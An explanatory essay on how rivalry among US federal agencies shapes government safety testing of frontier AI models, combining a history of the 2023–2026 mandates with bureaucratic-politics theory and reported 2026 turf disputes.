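# How Competition Between US Agencies Shapes Government AI Safety Testing

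## The agencies that test frontier AI for the US government

Several US federal agencies, including the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department, test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or want the authority to do so. Much of this testing happens before a company releases a model to the public, and companies take part voluntarily. Since 2023, two presidents have divided the work among the agencies in different ways. Political scientists study this kind of competition as bureaucratic politics, the view that government policy results partly from bargaining among agencies and officials with different interests.

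Agencies that test an AI model decide which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model and what results should cause concern, so two careful agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model. If their missions and budgets lead them to make these decisions differently, the choice of tester partly determines what the government will regard as dangerous.

### Evaluations and mandates

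An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. To find out how much a model would help a hacker, for example, testers might collect fifty programs, each with a security flaw they already know about, and ask the model to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. The score is the share of programs it breaks into. Before the test, they have to decide whether to use the model with its safeguards on, as the public will get it, or ask the developer for a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests. They also have to decide how long to give it, such as ten minutes per program or a day. Someone also has to judge whether a given score, such as 30 percent, is reassuring.

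An agency's mandate consists of the tasks and powers it receives by statute, executive order or presidential memorandum. The value of a mandate depends on legal authority, money, staff who understand the models, access to the models, and the right to make decisions or publish findings after testing. An agency may have some of these without the others. For example, it may have access to models months before the public does but no authority over their release, or it may have that authority but need to borrow testers.

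### Who can test what

The Commerce Department's testing center has changed its name twice. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's agency for measurement and standards. The vice president announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to a NIST timeline (2024). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Below, CAISI refers to the center under any of these names.

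Seven agencies matter most for testing. Their missions and roles were roughly as follows in June 2026, when Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, surveyed the field in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

| Agency | Mission | Part in testing AI models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department, inside NIST) | Measurement, standards, contact with the AI industry | Unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; tests of foreign models |
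| NSA and its AI Security Center (Department of War, formerly Defense) | Signals intelligence; protection of classified and military networks | Classified tests of cyber capabilities |
| Energy Department and its 17 national laboratories | Nuclear weapons, energy, basic science | Nuclear and radiological tests; classified facilities and supercomputers |
| CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Homeland Security) | Cyber defense of civilian agencies; advice to critical infrastructure | Joint lead on a classified cyber benchmark since June 2026 |
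| Treasury | Public finances; security of the financial sector | Joint lead on the same benchmark |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordination of the intelligence agencies | Analysis of foreign AI; test methods for national security uses, with the NSA |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House | Coordination of cybersecurity policy | Advice on the benchmark and on which models it should cover |

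In July 2026, the AI news site Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that CAISI's staff has a reputation as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST figures repeated in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

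Nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to act on the center's findings, as Transformer pointed out, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. The center had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in safety documents for their mid-2026 models, credited Britain's AI Security Institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The American tests may have been weaker, or their results may have gone only to officials.

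The NSA's strength is narrower and probably deeper. Horizon says the agency has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, so one general oversees both collecting foreign signals and defending the most sensitive American networks. Despite the rivalry, the NSA's AI Security Center has worked with CAISI on evaluations.

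The Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have classified facilities and long experience with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department's laboratories also operate some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first places to host frontier models in classified settings. If the government came to care about biological threats as much as it now cares about hacking, these laboratories would be an obvious choice to test models for them.

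The other four agencies have less testing capacity of their own. CISA knows the hospitals, utilities and civilian networks that attackers would target, but according to Horizon, it had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director. Treasury had done little on AI policy before 2026, and Horizon found little public information on which of its offices would do the new work. The Director of National Intelligence studies other countries' AI more than American models. ONCD has a few dozen staff and no testers of its own, but it reportedly led much of the drafting of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that created the classified benchmark and determined who would test.

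### Turf and safety doctrine

Turf is the area of policy that an agency treats as its own and defends against other agencies, and it may differ from the agency's legal mandate. Treasury, for instance, has long looked after the security of banks. In the spring of 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day. He later pressed for faster action on critical infrastructure in general. We can't tell from this episode alone whether Treasury was seeking new turf or Bessent was conscientiously responding to a threat to the banks, which need electricity to operate.

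A safety doctrine is an agency's settled view of which dangers matter, how to measure them, and when and how to act. Few agencies write theirs down in one place, but it shows in the tests they build, the thresholds they choose, and what they do when a model crosses one. Two agencies could run the same hacking test, get the same score and respond differently. One might want the developer to add safeguards, while the other might want early access for defenders or for its own operators. They could also disagree about whether hacking was the right thing to test. A model that does poorly at breaking into computers may still give useful advice to someone trying to culture a pathogen, and an agency that tests only for hacking will miss that danger.

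### The division of labor before 2026

President Joe Biden first divided the work in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). He told Commerce, through NIST, to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses, and to create benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. He also told Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require reports from developers of the largest models. These companies had to report on their training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their own red-teaming. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological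 sequence data. It did not oblige companies to let the government run tests.

Under the same order, the Energy Department was to build tools to detect whether a model's output might pose nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. Homeland Security was to assess how far AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Treasury was to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cyber risks. Three departments therefore had assignments involving biology, but the order did not clearly put any of them in charge of testing models for biological threats.

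Biden sorted out much of this a year later, on October 24, 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or National Security Memorandum 25. He divided the work by subject and by secrecy:

- CAISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, became industry's primary point of contact and led voluntary, unclassified testing before release. Its subjects were cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning what a model might do by itself. It could also test for risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights.
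- The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.
- The Energy Department led on nuclear and radiological risk, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. It was to test models both as they came and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make them more dangerous.
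- Classified chemical and biological testing had no single owner. Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI were to draw up a joint plan, and Energy was to set up a pilot project.

CISA's job was to apply CAISI's guidance. Under the White House memorandum, every agency that tested a model had to share the results with CAISI within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, CAISI would tell the developer. On paper, a small office in a standards agency was the hub of the system. But Biden made the agencies that wanted to use a model for national security, not CAISI, responsible for judging whether it was fit for that use.

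Within a month, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce on November 20, 2024, with CAISI as chair. The founding members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. They were to work jointly on developing test methods, assessing risks and red-teaming. Treasury, ONCD and the Director of National Intelligence were not founding members. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

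Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center CAISI on June 3, 2025. Under the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it stayed in NIST, remained industry's main contact, and kept its voluntary agreements and its lead on unclassified evaluations. Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement does not mention system autonomy or civil rights, both of which are in Biden's memorandum, although the memorandum was still in force and the words "such as" allowed for other risks. CAISI was also given the new tasks of looking for backdoors and other hidden behavior in adversaries' models and, although its staff specialize in measurement, representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

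Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the move as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. The center's task list partly supports both views. Most of the testing duties remained, but competition with other countries became a much larger part of the center's purpose.

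### Why these mandates can move quickly

Nearly all of these assignments came from a president or a cabinet secretary, and a successor can withdraw them with a signature. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, when it was less than fifteen months old. In the same order, published as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda. Memorandum 25 remained in effect until June 2026, when Trump rescinded it and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which assigns tasks to the NSA, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence but none to Commerce.

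Authority to test AI models can move between agencies faster than the ability to do the testing. A president could quickly assign testing for nuclear risks to the Commerce Department, but the classified facilities and most of the people who can recognize a dangerous answer would still be in the weapons laboratories. An agency that loses the assignment can therefore keep the ability to test and remain a contender for the work.

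Congress has written little of the arrangement into law. Transformer reported that CAISI's duties had no basis in statute as of July 2026, though the House Science Committee had just taken up a bill that would provide one. The main exception is the NSA's AI Security Center. The NSA set it up on its own in September 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024), and Congress later wrote it into law in section 6504 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The section, reproduced in *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center* on AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, directs the center to develop guidance against techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information about them, and to promote secure AI use in national security systems and the defense industry. It does not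 list testing frontier models as a function, although the NSA's director may add others. The director may also close the center three years after the act became law, but must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees at least six months beforehand.

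## Why agencies seek and guard authority

Most mandates for testing AI come from the president, so an agency that wants to keep the work has to keep persuading the White House not to move it. Since the 1960s, political scientists and economists have offered several explanations of why agencies seek and guard authority, including money, independence, a sense of mission and reputation. These explanations lead to different predictions about how an agency will respond when offered a new task. Much of the early research drew on the Pentagon and the Cold War.

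### One decision explained three ways

In October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's advisers considered doing nothing, applying diplomatic pressure, secretly approaching Fidel Castro, invading, bombing the sites, or blockading the island. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1968), gives three separate explanations of Kennedy's choice. Allison expanded the paper into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

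Allison's rational policy model (Model I) treats a government as one person who lists the options, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. On this account, the blockade was a sensible middle course because it showed resolve without an attack on Soviet troops, left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and kept an air strike available if the blockade failed. Allison thought most foreign policy analysts reasoned this way without noticing that they were using a model.

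The organizational process model (Model II) starts from the fact that a president can use only what large organizations have prepared. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force had no plan for one, but it did have a plan for large-scale bombing of Cuba, which its planners turned into an attack of at least 500 sorties. Their manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, and the general in charge would not promise to destroy more than 90 percent of them. In the second week of the crisis, a closer look showed that the missiles would take about six days to move, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

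In the bureaucratic politics model (Model III), decisions result from bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and degrees of influence. The three advisers the president trusted most, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, Attorney General Robert Kennedy and presidential counsel Theodore Sorensen, formed a coalition for the blockade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), John McCone, wanted the air strike, and Allison argued that President Kennedy's view of its supporters counted against it. Allison's model popularized the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit," meaning that officials' opinions follow from their posts.

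Rivalry between agencies affected the Cuban missile crisis even before Kennedy saw the photographs. An interagency committee decided on October 4 to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the CIA and the Air Force then argued about whose pilots should fly it. The successful flight took place on October 14. Each agency had a reasonable case, since the CIA's planes had better protection against Soviet missiles and the Air Force was better placed to handle a shootdown. But they were also continuing an old dispute over which of them controlled this kind of intelligence work.

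The three explanations can all be partly right. For example, a president may hear from advisers who each want something different, then choose sensibly from options limited by military routines.

### Which tasks an agency wants

Allison's models do not tell us which tasks a particular agency will want. Morton Halperin, in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, approached this through what he called organizational essence, the dominant view inside an agency of what its missions and capabilities should be. Halperin had worked in the Pentagon and on the staff of the National Security Council. He made roughly four predictions:

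- An agency fights hardest for the money and freedom to carry out the work at its core, and resists losing any of it.
- It takes on additional work if a rival could use that work to threaten the core.
- It neglects tasks outside its essence, even those it could do well.
- It sometimes tries to get rid of a growing sideline, because the specialists who come with it might change what the agency is.

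US Air Force officers saw air combat and bombing as their real work, so they designed planes and trained pilots for fighting enemy aircraft. They neglected support for soldiers on the ground, which a war like Vietnam was more likely to require. After the Second World War, some Army ground officers were content to let the Air Force leave and become a separate service, because they feared that aviators would otherwise come to dominate the Army.

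If Halperin is right, the NSA will fight for tests of a model's hacking ability and take little interest in whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen. That pattern alone would be weak evidence for his theory, because the NSA employs many skilled hackers and few biologists, and a president who cared only about good testing would divide the work the same way. The evidence would be stronger if the NSA also resisted sharing cyber tests with another agency that has the skill to run them.

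Halperin also warned that an action that looks carefully planned may be a shaky compromise between rival parts of the government. An executive order that assigns one benchmark to several agencies could be such a compromise, or its drafters may have wanted several kinds of expertise.

Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) described the same rivalry in terms of territory, dividing each agency's policy area into zones. The agency alone decides policy in its heartland, and it dominates the surrounding fringe, where others have some influence. Several agencies have influence in the no-man's-land beyond the fringe, but none dominates. The outer zones are areas where another agency dominates and, farthest out, areas where the first agency has no influence. Downs expected agencies to watch their borders closely, because a neighbor's new program can reduce the need for their own.

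Downs's zones fit the division of labor in Biden's 2024 memorandum fairly well. Testing AI for nuclear risks was in the Energy Department's heartland, while classified testing for chemical and biological risks was in a no-man's-land. An agency in a no-man's-land can try to take over the work, or it can leave the work undone and expect another agency to do it. The zones help to locate disputes, but we can't use them to predict which of these an agency will do.

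The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that agencies always want to expand. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he drew on studies of organizations including the armed forces, the CIA, the Forest Service and public schools, and argued that each develops a culture around its critical tasks. He thought agency leaders most want autonomy, meaning a task that is clearly theirs, few rivals, and few outsiders telling them how to do it. They welcome a larger budget if it doesn't reduce their autonomy. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for nearly half a century, kept it out of drug enforcement for decades. The work would have brought more agents and money, but it would also have exposed agents to bribery and put the bureau's reputation at risk.

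Wilson turned such cases into advice for agency heads who want autonomy. He told them to look for tasks that nobody else is doing and to fight anyone who tries to take theirs. He also told them to avoid tasks that are far from their core mission, or that will split their supporters or create enemies. He warned them to be wary of joint ventures, because they will share the blame without having control. An agency head following this advice might refuse to certify that an AI model is safe, even if the job came with a large budget. Any certified model that later contributed to a disaster would damage the agency, and developers whose models failed certification would complain to Congress.

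In *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, Daniel Drezner (2000) called agencies founded to advance a cause "missionary institutions" and compared two of them, the Peace Corps and the State Department's human rights bureau. He found that an agency insulated from the rest of the bureaucracy is more likely to keep its founding idea alive but has little influence on other agencies. An agency placed inside a larger department may spread its idea, or lose it under pressure from colleagues with other priorities. CAISI's founders put an office for AI safety inside a long-established standards agency, which gave it experienced colleagues and placed it in a department whose main interest is commerce.

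Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explained how an agency can become powerful without much help from statute. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) and *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argued that politicians defer to an agency when several audiences believe it can do something no other agency can. His main example in the later book is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence of its safety, and while she waited, doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. The episode made Kelsey famous and helped persuade Congress to strengthen the agency's powers in 1962.

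Reputation matters more to an agency with little legal power. Companies choose whether to let CAISI test their models, and they have more reason to agree if its testers find problems that the companies' own staff missed. But concern for reputation can distort an agency's judgment. A drug regulator gets blamed for approving a harmful drug, while few people notice the patients who suffered because it delayed a good one. Officials who test AI could likewise concentrate on failures that would embarrass them and give less attention to harms that nobody would trace to their agency.

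### Do officials want bigger budgets?

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the economist William Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget. He argued that salary, reputation, power, patronage and the ability to change things all tend to rise with the budget, so even a public-spirited official has reason to want more money. His 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, made the argument famous.

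Niskanen saw the bureau as a seller with one customer, its political sponsor. The bureau offers a whole program for a total sum, rather than a price per unit of output, and the sponsor can take it or leave it. The bureau knows roughly how much the sponsor values the program, but the sponsor does not know the lowest cost at which the bureau could deliver it. A textbook chapter, *Inefficiency of Bureaucracy* (2003), adds that politicians in this model have little incentive to find out.

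Suppose a bureau inspects factories, and its sponsor values Q inspections a year at 100Q − Q² thousand dollars. Each inspection is worth less than the one before, because the bureau visits the most dangerous factories first. Each inspection costs $60,000.

| Inspections | Value to sponsor | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 |
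| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

The efficient number of inspections is 20, where the value of one more, 100 − 2Q, equals its cost of 60. But a bureau that wants the largest budget will propose 40 inspections for 2,400. If the only alternative is no inspections at all, the sponsor has no reason to refuse, since it is no worse off. The first 20 inspections produce a gain of 400, and the next 20 cancel that gain because they cost 1,200 but are worth only 800. The bureau carries out each inspection as cheaply as possible, but it does twice as many as it should.

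When costs are lower, the bureau also wastes money. If an inspection costs 40, the efficient number is 30. The bureau will do 50, because the sponsor's valuation peaks there at 2,500 and a larger program would not bring in more money. Those 50 inspections need cost only 2,000, so the bureau has 500 to spare and no reason to reveal it. Niskanen concluded that an agency in this position will take little interest in its costs. Whether costs are high or low, a bureau gains if its sponsor values its work more highly, so he expected bureaus to promote their work, including by claiming a public need or military requirement that the country must meet whatever the cost. In the Cold War dispute over a supposed missile gap, for example, larger threat estimates supported larger budgets.

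The model depends on a passive sponsor. The political scientists Miller and Moe argued that Niskanen had left out most of what legislators can do. In the example, a sponsor that discovered the true cost of 60 per inspection could order 20 inspections and pay 1,200. It could also ask another agency for a competing offer. Niskanen's all-or-nothing bargain therefore fits AI testing less well when two agencies can run the same test.

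Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, questioned whether senior officials want large budgets. He pointed out in 1985 that much of a department's money may go straight to pensioners, contractors or other public bodies, which does little for the people at the top. Winning a bigger budget takes a lot of their effort, and everyone in the department shares the benefits. Dunleavy expected senior officials instead to reshape their agency so that they could do interesting policy work with a small group of able colleagues, close to the center of power. They would be glad to hand routine work and its large payroll to someone else. With its small staff and place in the White House, ONCD looks more like Dunleavy's ideal agency than Niskanen's.

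Tests of the budget theory have given it limited support. In *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected studies from several countries. Officials generally asked for more money than politicians gave them, but there was weaker evidence that they got their way or that a growing budget raised their pay. In the same volume, Niskanen revised his view to say that officials wanted to maximize the discretionary part of the budget, which is what is left after paying the minimum cost of the work. In the first example, such a bureau would carry out the efficient 20 inspections, charge the full 1,600 and have 400 left for better offices, extra staff or research its officials enjoyed.

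Dunleavy's theory was also challenged in 2000, when David Marsh, Martin Smith and David Richards argued from a study of four British departments that he had underestimated how much politicians drove the reforms that moved routine services out of departments. The theory seemed to explain why senior officials had accepted these reforms, but the fact that officials benefit from a reform is weak evidence that they caused it.

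### How much the president decides

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1972) objected that Allison and his colleagues had made the president look almost helpless. Presidents choose agency heads, decide whose advice to hear, influence budgets, and can transfer tasks or create new organizations. An agency's interests therefore depend partly on what the president wants. Krasner accepted that agencies sometimes make policy on their own, but he thought this happened when a president wasn't paying attention, and that presidents pay attention to what they care about. He also objected on moral grounds that if the bureaucracy produced the Vietnam War, voters have no reason to punish the presidents who fought it.

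Krasner reexamined the missile crisis and concluded that Kennedy's most important choice was to rule out doing nothing or relying on diplomacy, which no agency forced him to do. Kennedy also had reasons to avoid an air strike apart from the Air Force's figures. He did not want to be responsible for another Pearl Harbor, and he could still bomb the sites if a blockade failed. Krasner attributed only five of the ten lost days to the quarrel over the U-2, and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather.

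He found Allison more convincing on how agencies carry out decisions. Kennedy was following the blockade hour by hour and told the Navy to move it closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, but the ships apparently did not move when he ordered it. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew it had made contact with Soviet vessels. Even a president who concentrates on a single problem can lose control of details that might start a war.

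Robert Art added in 1973 that senior officials often share a basic outlook, which leaves little to bargain over. When American presidents decided to intervene in Korea and the Dominican Republic, their advisers agreed on the need for force. When advisers disagree, the president can pick the side he prefers. In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Hammond asked why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. They found two plausible reasons. An agency may have supporters in Congress who can make trouble for the president, or it may know things that he doesn't. They also cited a 1975 study in which Wilfrid Kohl compared several models of foreign policymaking and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his top aides were inattentive or had no clear preferences.

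Snyder, who studied the issues that presidents took up at National Security Council meetings between 1947 and 1993, points out, however, that no president can deal personally with every part of national security. A president may well care which agency leads on AI, but is much less likely to care how many hours testers give a model to break into a program, or what score should worry them. These details can determine whether the model passes.

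AI testing gives some support to both sides of this argument. Presidents and their appointees created most of the mandates and have revoked several, as Krasner would expect. But the test results are technical and often secret, so the agencies that hold them have the kind of informational advantage that Bendor and Hammond described. Agency interests should be easier to see in how tests are designed and reported than in a president's choice of who runs them.

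### Do opinions follow from posts?

The Cuban missile crisis gives weak support to the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit," meaning that officials' positions reflect their agencies' interests. McNamara headed the Defense Department, yet he opposed the generals' air strike and at first saw little need for a military response. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen had no foreign policy agency to defend. Krasner found a similar mismatch over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, when the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy and the secretary of state defended the military's position.

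Allison had made his strongest claim about a narrower set of disputes, those over budgets and weapons purchases. In the late 1940s, the Air Force wanted the B-36 bomber, which competed for money with the Navy's aircraft carriers. Predictably, Admiral Arthur Radford told Congress that the bomber was a bad gamble, while Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington praised its ability to destroy distant targets.

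Robert Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022) offers more systematic evidence, based on human coding and automated analysis of 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises. Contrary to Allison's saying, advisers' posts did not predict which policies they promoted. But the posts did affect what information advisers gave the president and how uncertain they made it sound. A president who listened mainly to diplomats would therefore have a different picture of a crisis from one who listened mainly to defense officials, even if both groups recommended the same response.

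People's own outlooks matter too. In *The Role of Advisors*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues find that advisers' ideological leanings shape how they interpret events, as do their organizations and social surroundings. In a separate study of 2,685 deliberations between 1947 and 1988, the same group found that presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. A person's outlook is often hard to separate from an agency's influence, because people who worry about foreign hackers may choose to work for the NSA. Long service among like-minded colleagues could then strengthen their beliefs.

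This research suggests looking closely at what each agency measures and reports. Officials from CAISI and the NSA could both want a safe release and give honest advice, but if one has spent a month testing a model's hacking skills and the other its knowledge of chemistry, they will tell the White House about different dangers.

### Problems in the models' logic

Bendor and Hammond admired Allison's work but thought his models needed rebuilding. They classified models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether the decision-makers share goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. Allison seemed to intend Models II and III as different theories, but his descriptions allowed both to fall into the same category, with several decision-makers who have conflicting goals, limited rationality and incomplete information. If the two models share their assumptions,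 a case that supports one cannot easily count against the other.

They also argued that organizations with simple routines can behave in complex, unpredictable ways. For example, a rule might set next year's value at 3.7 times this year's value, times one minus this year's value. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, then 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and it never settles down. The rule involves no chance, yet most people would take the results for random numbers. Routines can also make organizations smarter than their members, because specialists work on different parts of a problem at once. A standard procedure might make a testing agency slow to recognize a new danger, but without one the agency could not compare this year's models with last year's.

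They complained that Model III leaves almost nothing out. It includes personalities, friendships, old debts, deadlines, misunderstandings and formal powers but gives little indication of how much each matters, so an analyst can always find something in it to fit the outcome. Allison also failed to separate conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs. Kennedy's advisers may all have wanted to remove the missiles without a war and honestly disagreed about how. In that case, they had reason to persuade one another with evidence, and a heated argument would tell us little about their agencies' interests.

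Allison also had not given the rational explanation a fair chance. Bendor and Hammond described a simple inspection game in which the United States prefers to inspect Cuba closely only if the Soviet Union is likely to send missiles, and the Soviet Union prefers to send them only if inspection is lax. Any fixed policy by one side gives the other a reason to change its own, so each side does best by being unpredictable. Erratic inspections could therefore be good strategy, although an outsider might blame them on feuding agencies. Allison and Philip Zelikow revised the book in 1999, but the historian Barton Bernstein judged in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition left some of the old conceptual problems unsolved.

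### Observations for and against agency interest

Together, these theories can explain too much, because Downs or Niskanen can account for an agency asking for more testing work and Wilson can account for it turning work down. To avoid this, an analyst has to decide in advance which tasks are central to the agency, then look for cases where its interests and the evidence of danger support different decisions. Showing that an agency would gain from a finding also does not show that the finding is wrong, and an agency with nothing to gain may still have tested badly.

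None of the observations below is decisive alone, but they help separate agency interest from the other main explanations: honest judgment, technical skill, personal conviction and presidential choice.

| Where to look | Counts for agency interest | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials change their estimate of a danger when money or a mandate is at stake, without new evidence | They change it after new test results or incidents |
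| Cost to the agency | Their recommendations consistently protect or enlarge its core work | They recommend something that costs it money, staff or control |
| Different agencies, same evidence | Each prefers the remedy that it already provides | They agree despite their different missions |
| Rivals with equal skill | The agency resists sharing its core tests with them | It shares the work or hands it over |
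| Change of leadership | Leaders with different backgrounds defend the same position | The position changes with the person in charge |
| The president's wishes | The agency departs from them, or fills in details that suit it while he is inattentive | It follows his stated policy and changes course when he does |
| Internal records | Officials discuss turf or funding when they choose tests and thresholds | They discuss evidence, technical limits or legal duties |

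## How authority over AI testing changed hands in 2026

At the start of 2026, CAISI led the government's unclassified testing and was the main contact for AI companies. By December, the NSA's director decided which models needed special scrutiny, the Director of National Intelligence headed the president's AI task force, and CAISI officials were reportedly answering to the White House. The two presidential documents behind part of this change are public, but accounts of most of the bargaining around them come from reporters' unnamed sources, who may have had a stake in the outcome.

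### Mythos and the question of access

The contest started with a crisis in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The administration came to worry about hacking more than any other AI danger, which helped the agencies that employ hackers.

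Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models without restrictions, and War Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The NSA still got access to Mythos, even though it is part of Hegseth's department. In late April, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI had access and CISA did not, while the White House was still negotiating with the company. No agency could test the model unless Anthropic agreed, so the company's consent arguably mattered more at this point than any agency's mandate.

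Mythos may have sped up a shift that had already begun. On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. One of its two unnamed sources said officials had been working on the plan before Mythos came out.

### CAISI loses its new director

Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on Monday, April 20, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to unnamed sources in a Washington Post story quoted by Slashdot (2026). Officials were reportedly worried about his time at Anthropic, and one source said Commerce had not told some senior White House figures about the choice in advance.

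*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a milder account, also from unnamed sources, in which the Commerce Department reversed its own decision while Burns was still being onboarded. Both accounts say he was gone within days, but they differ on who made the decision. If the Post is right, the department needed the approval of the president's staff to choose the head of its own testing center. The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

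At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who heads ONCD. Reuters attributed this to a senior Commerce official whom the news site The Information quoted in October. The invitation is odd if agency heads want autonomy above all, as Wilson expected. Lutnick may have needed allies in the White House, or he may have thought the center would work better with their help.

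### The "knife fight"

On May 5, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. That Friday, CAISI removed the announcement from its website. The Washington Post attributed the removal to White House "sensitivity", according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that CAISI's staff were ordered to remove the page but given no explanation, and that the link led to an error message by Monday afternoon and later to the center's general website.

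There is no sign that the agreements ended. But CAISI depends on companies' willingness to cooperate, and a public announcement would have helped establish it as the place to take a new model for testing. The White House could remove that advantage without changing any law or order.

ONCD proposed a large center for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials objected. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post story by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person calling the dispute a "knife fight." Its account of the proposal relies on two people who spoke anonymously because the proposal was not yet public.

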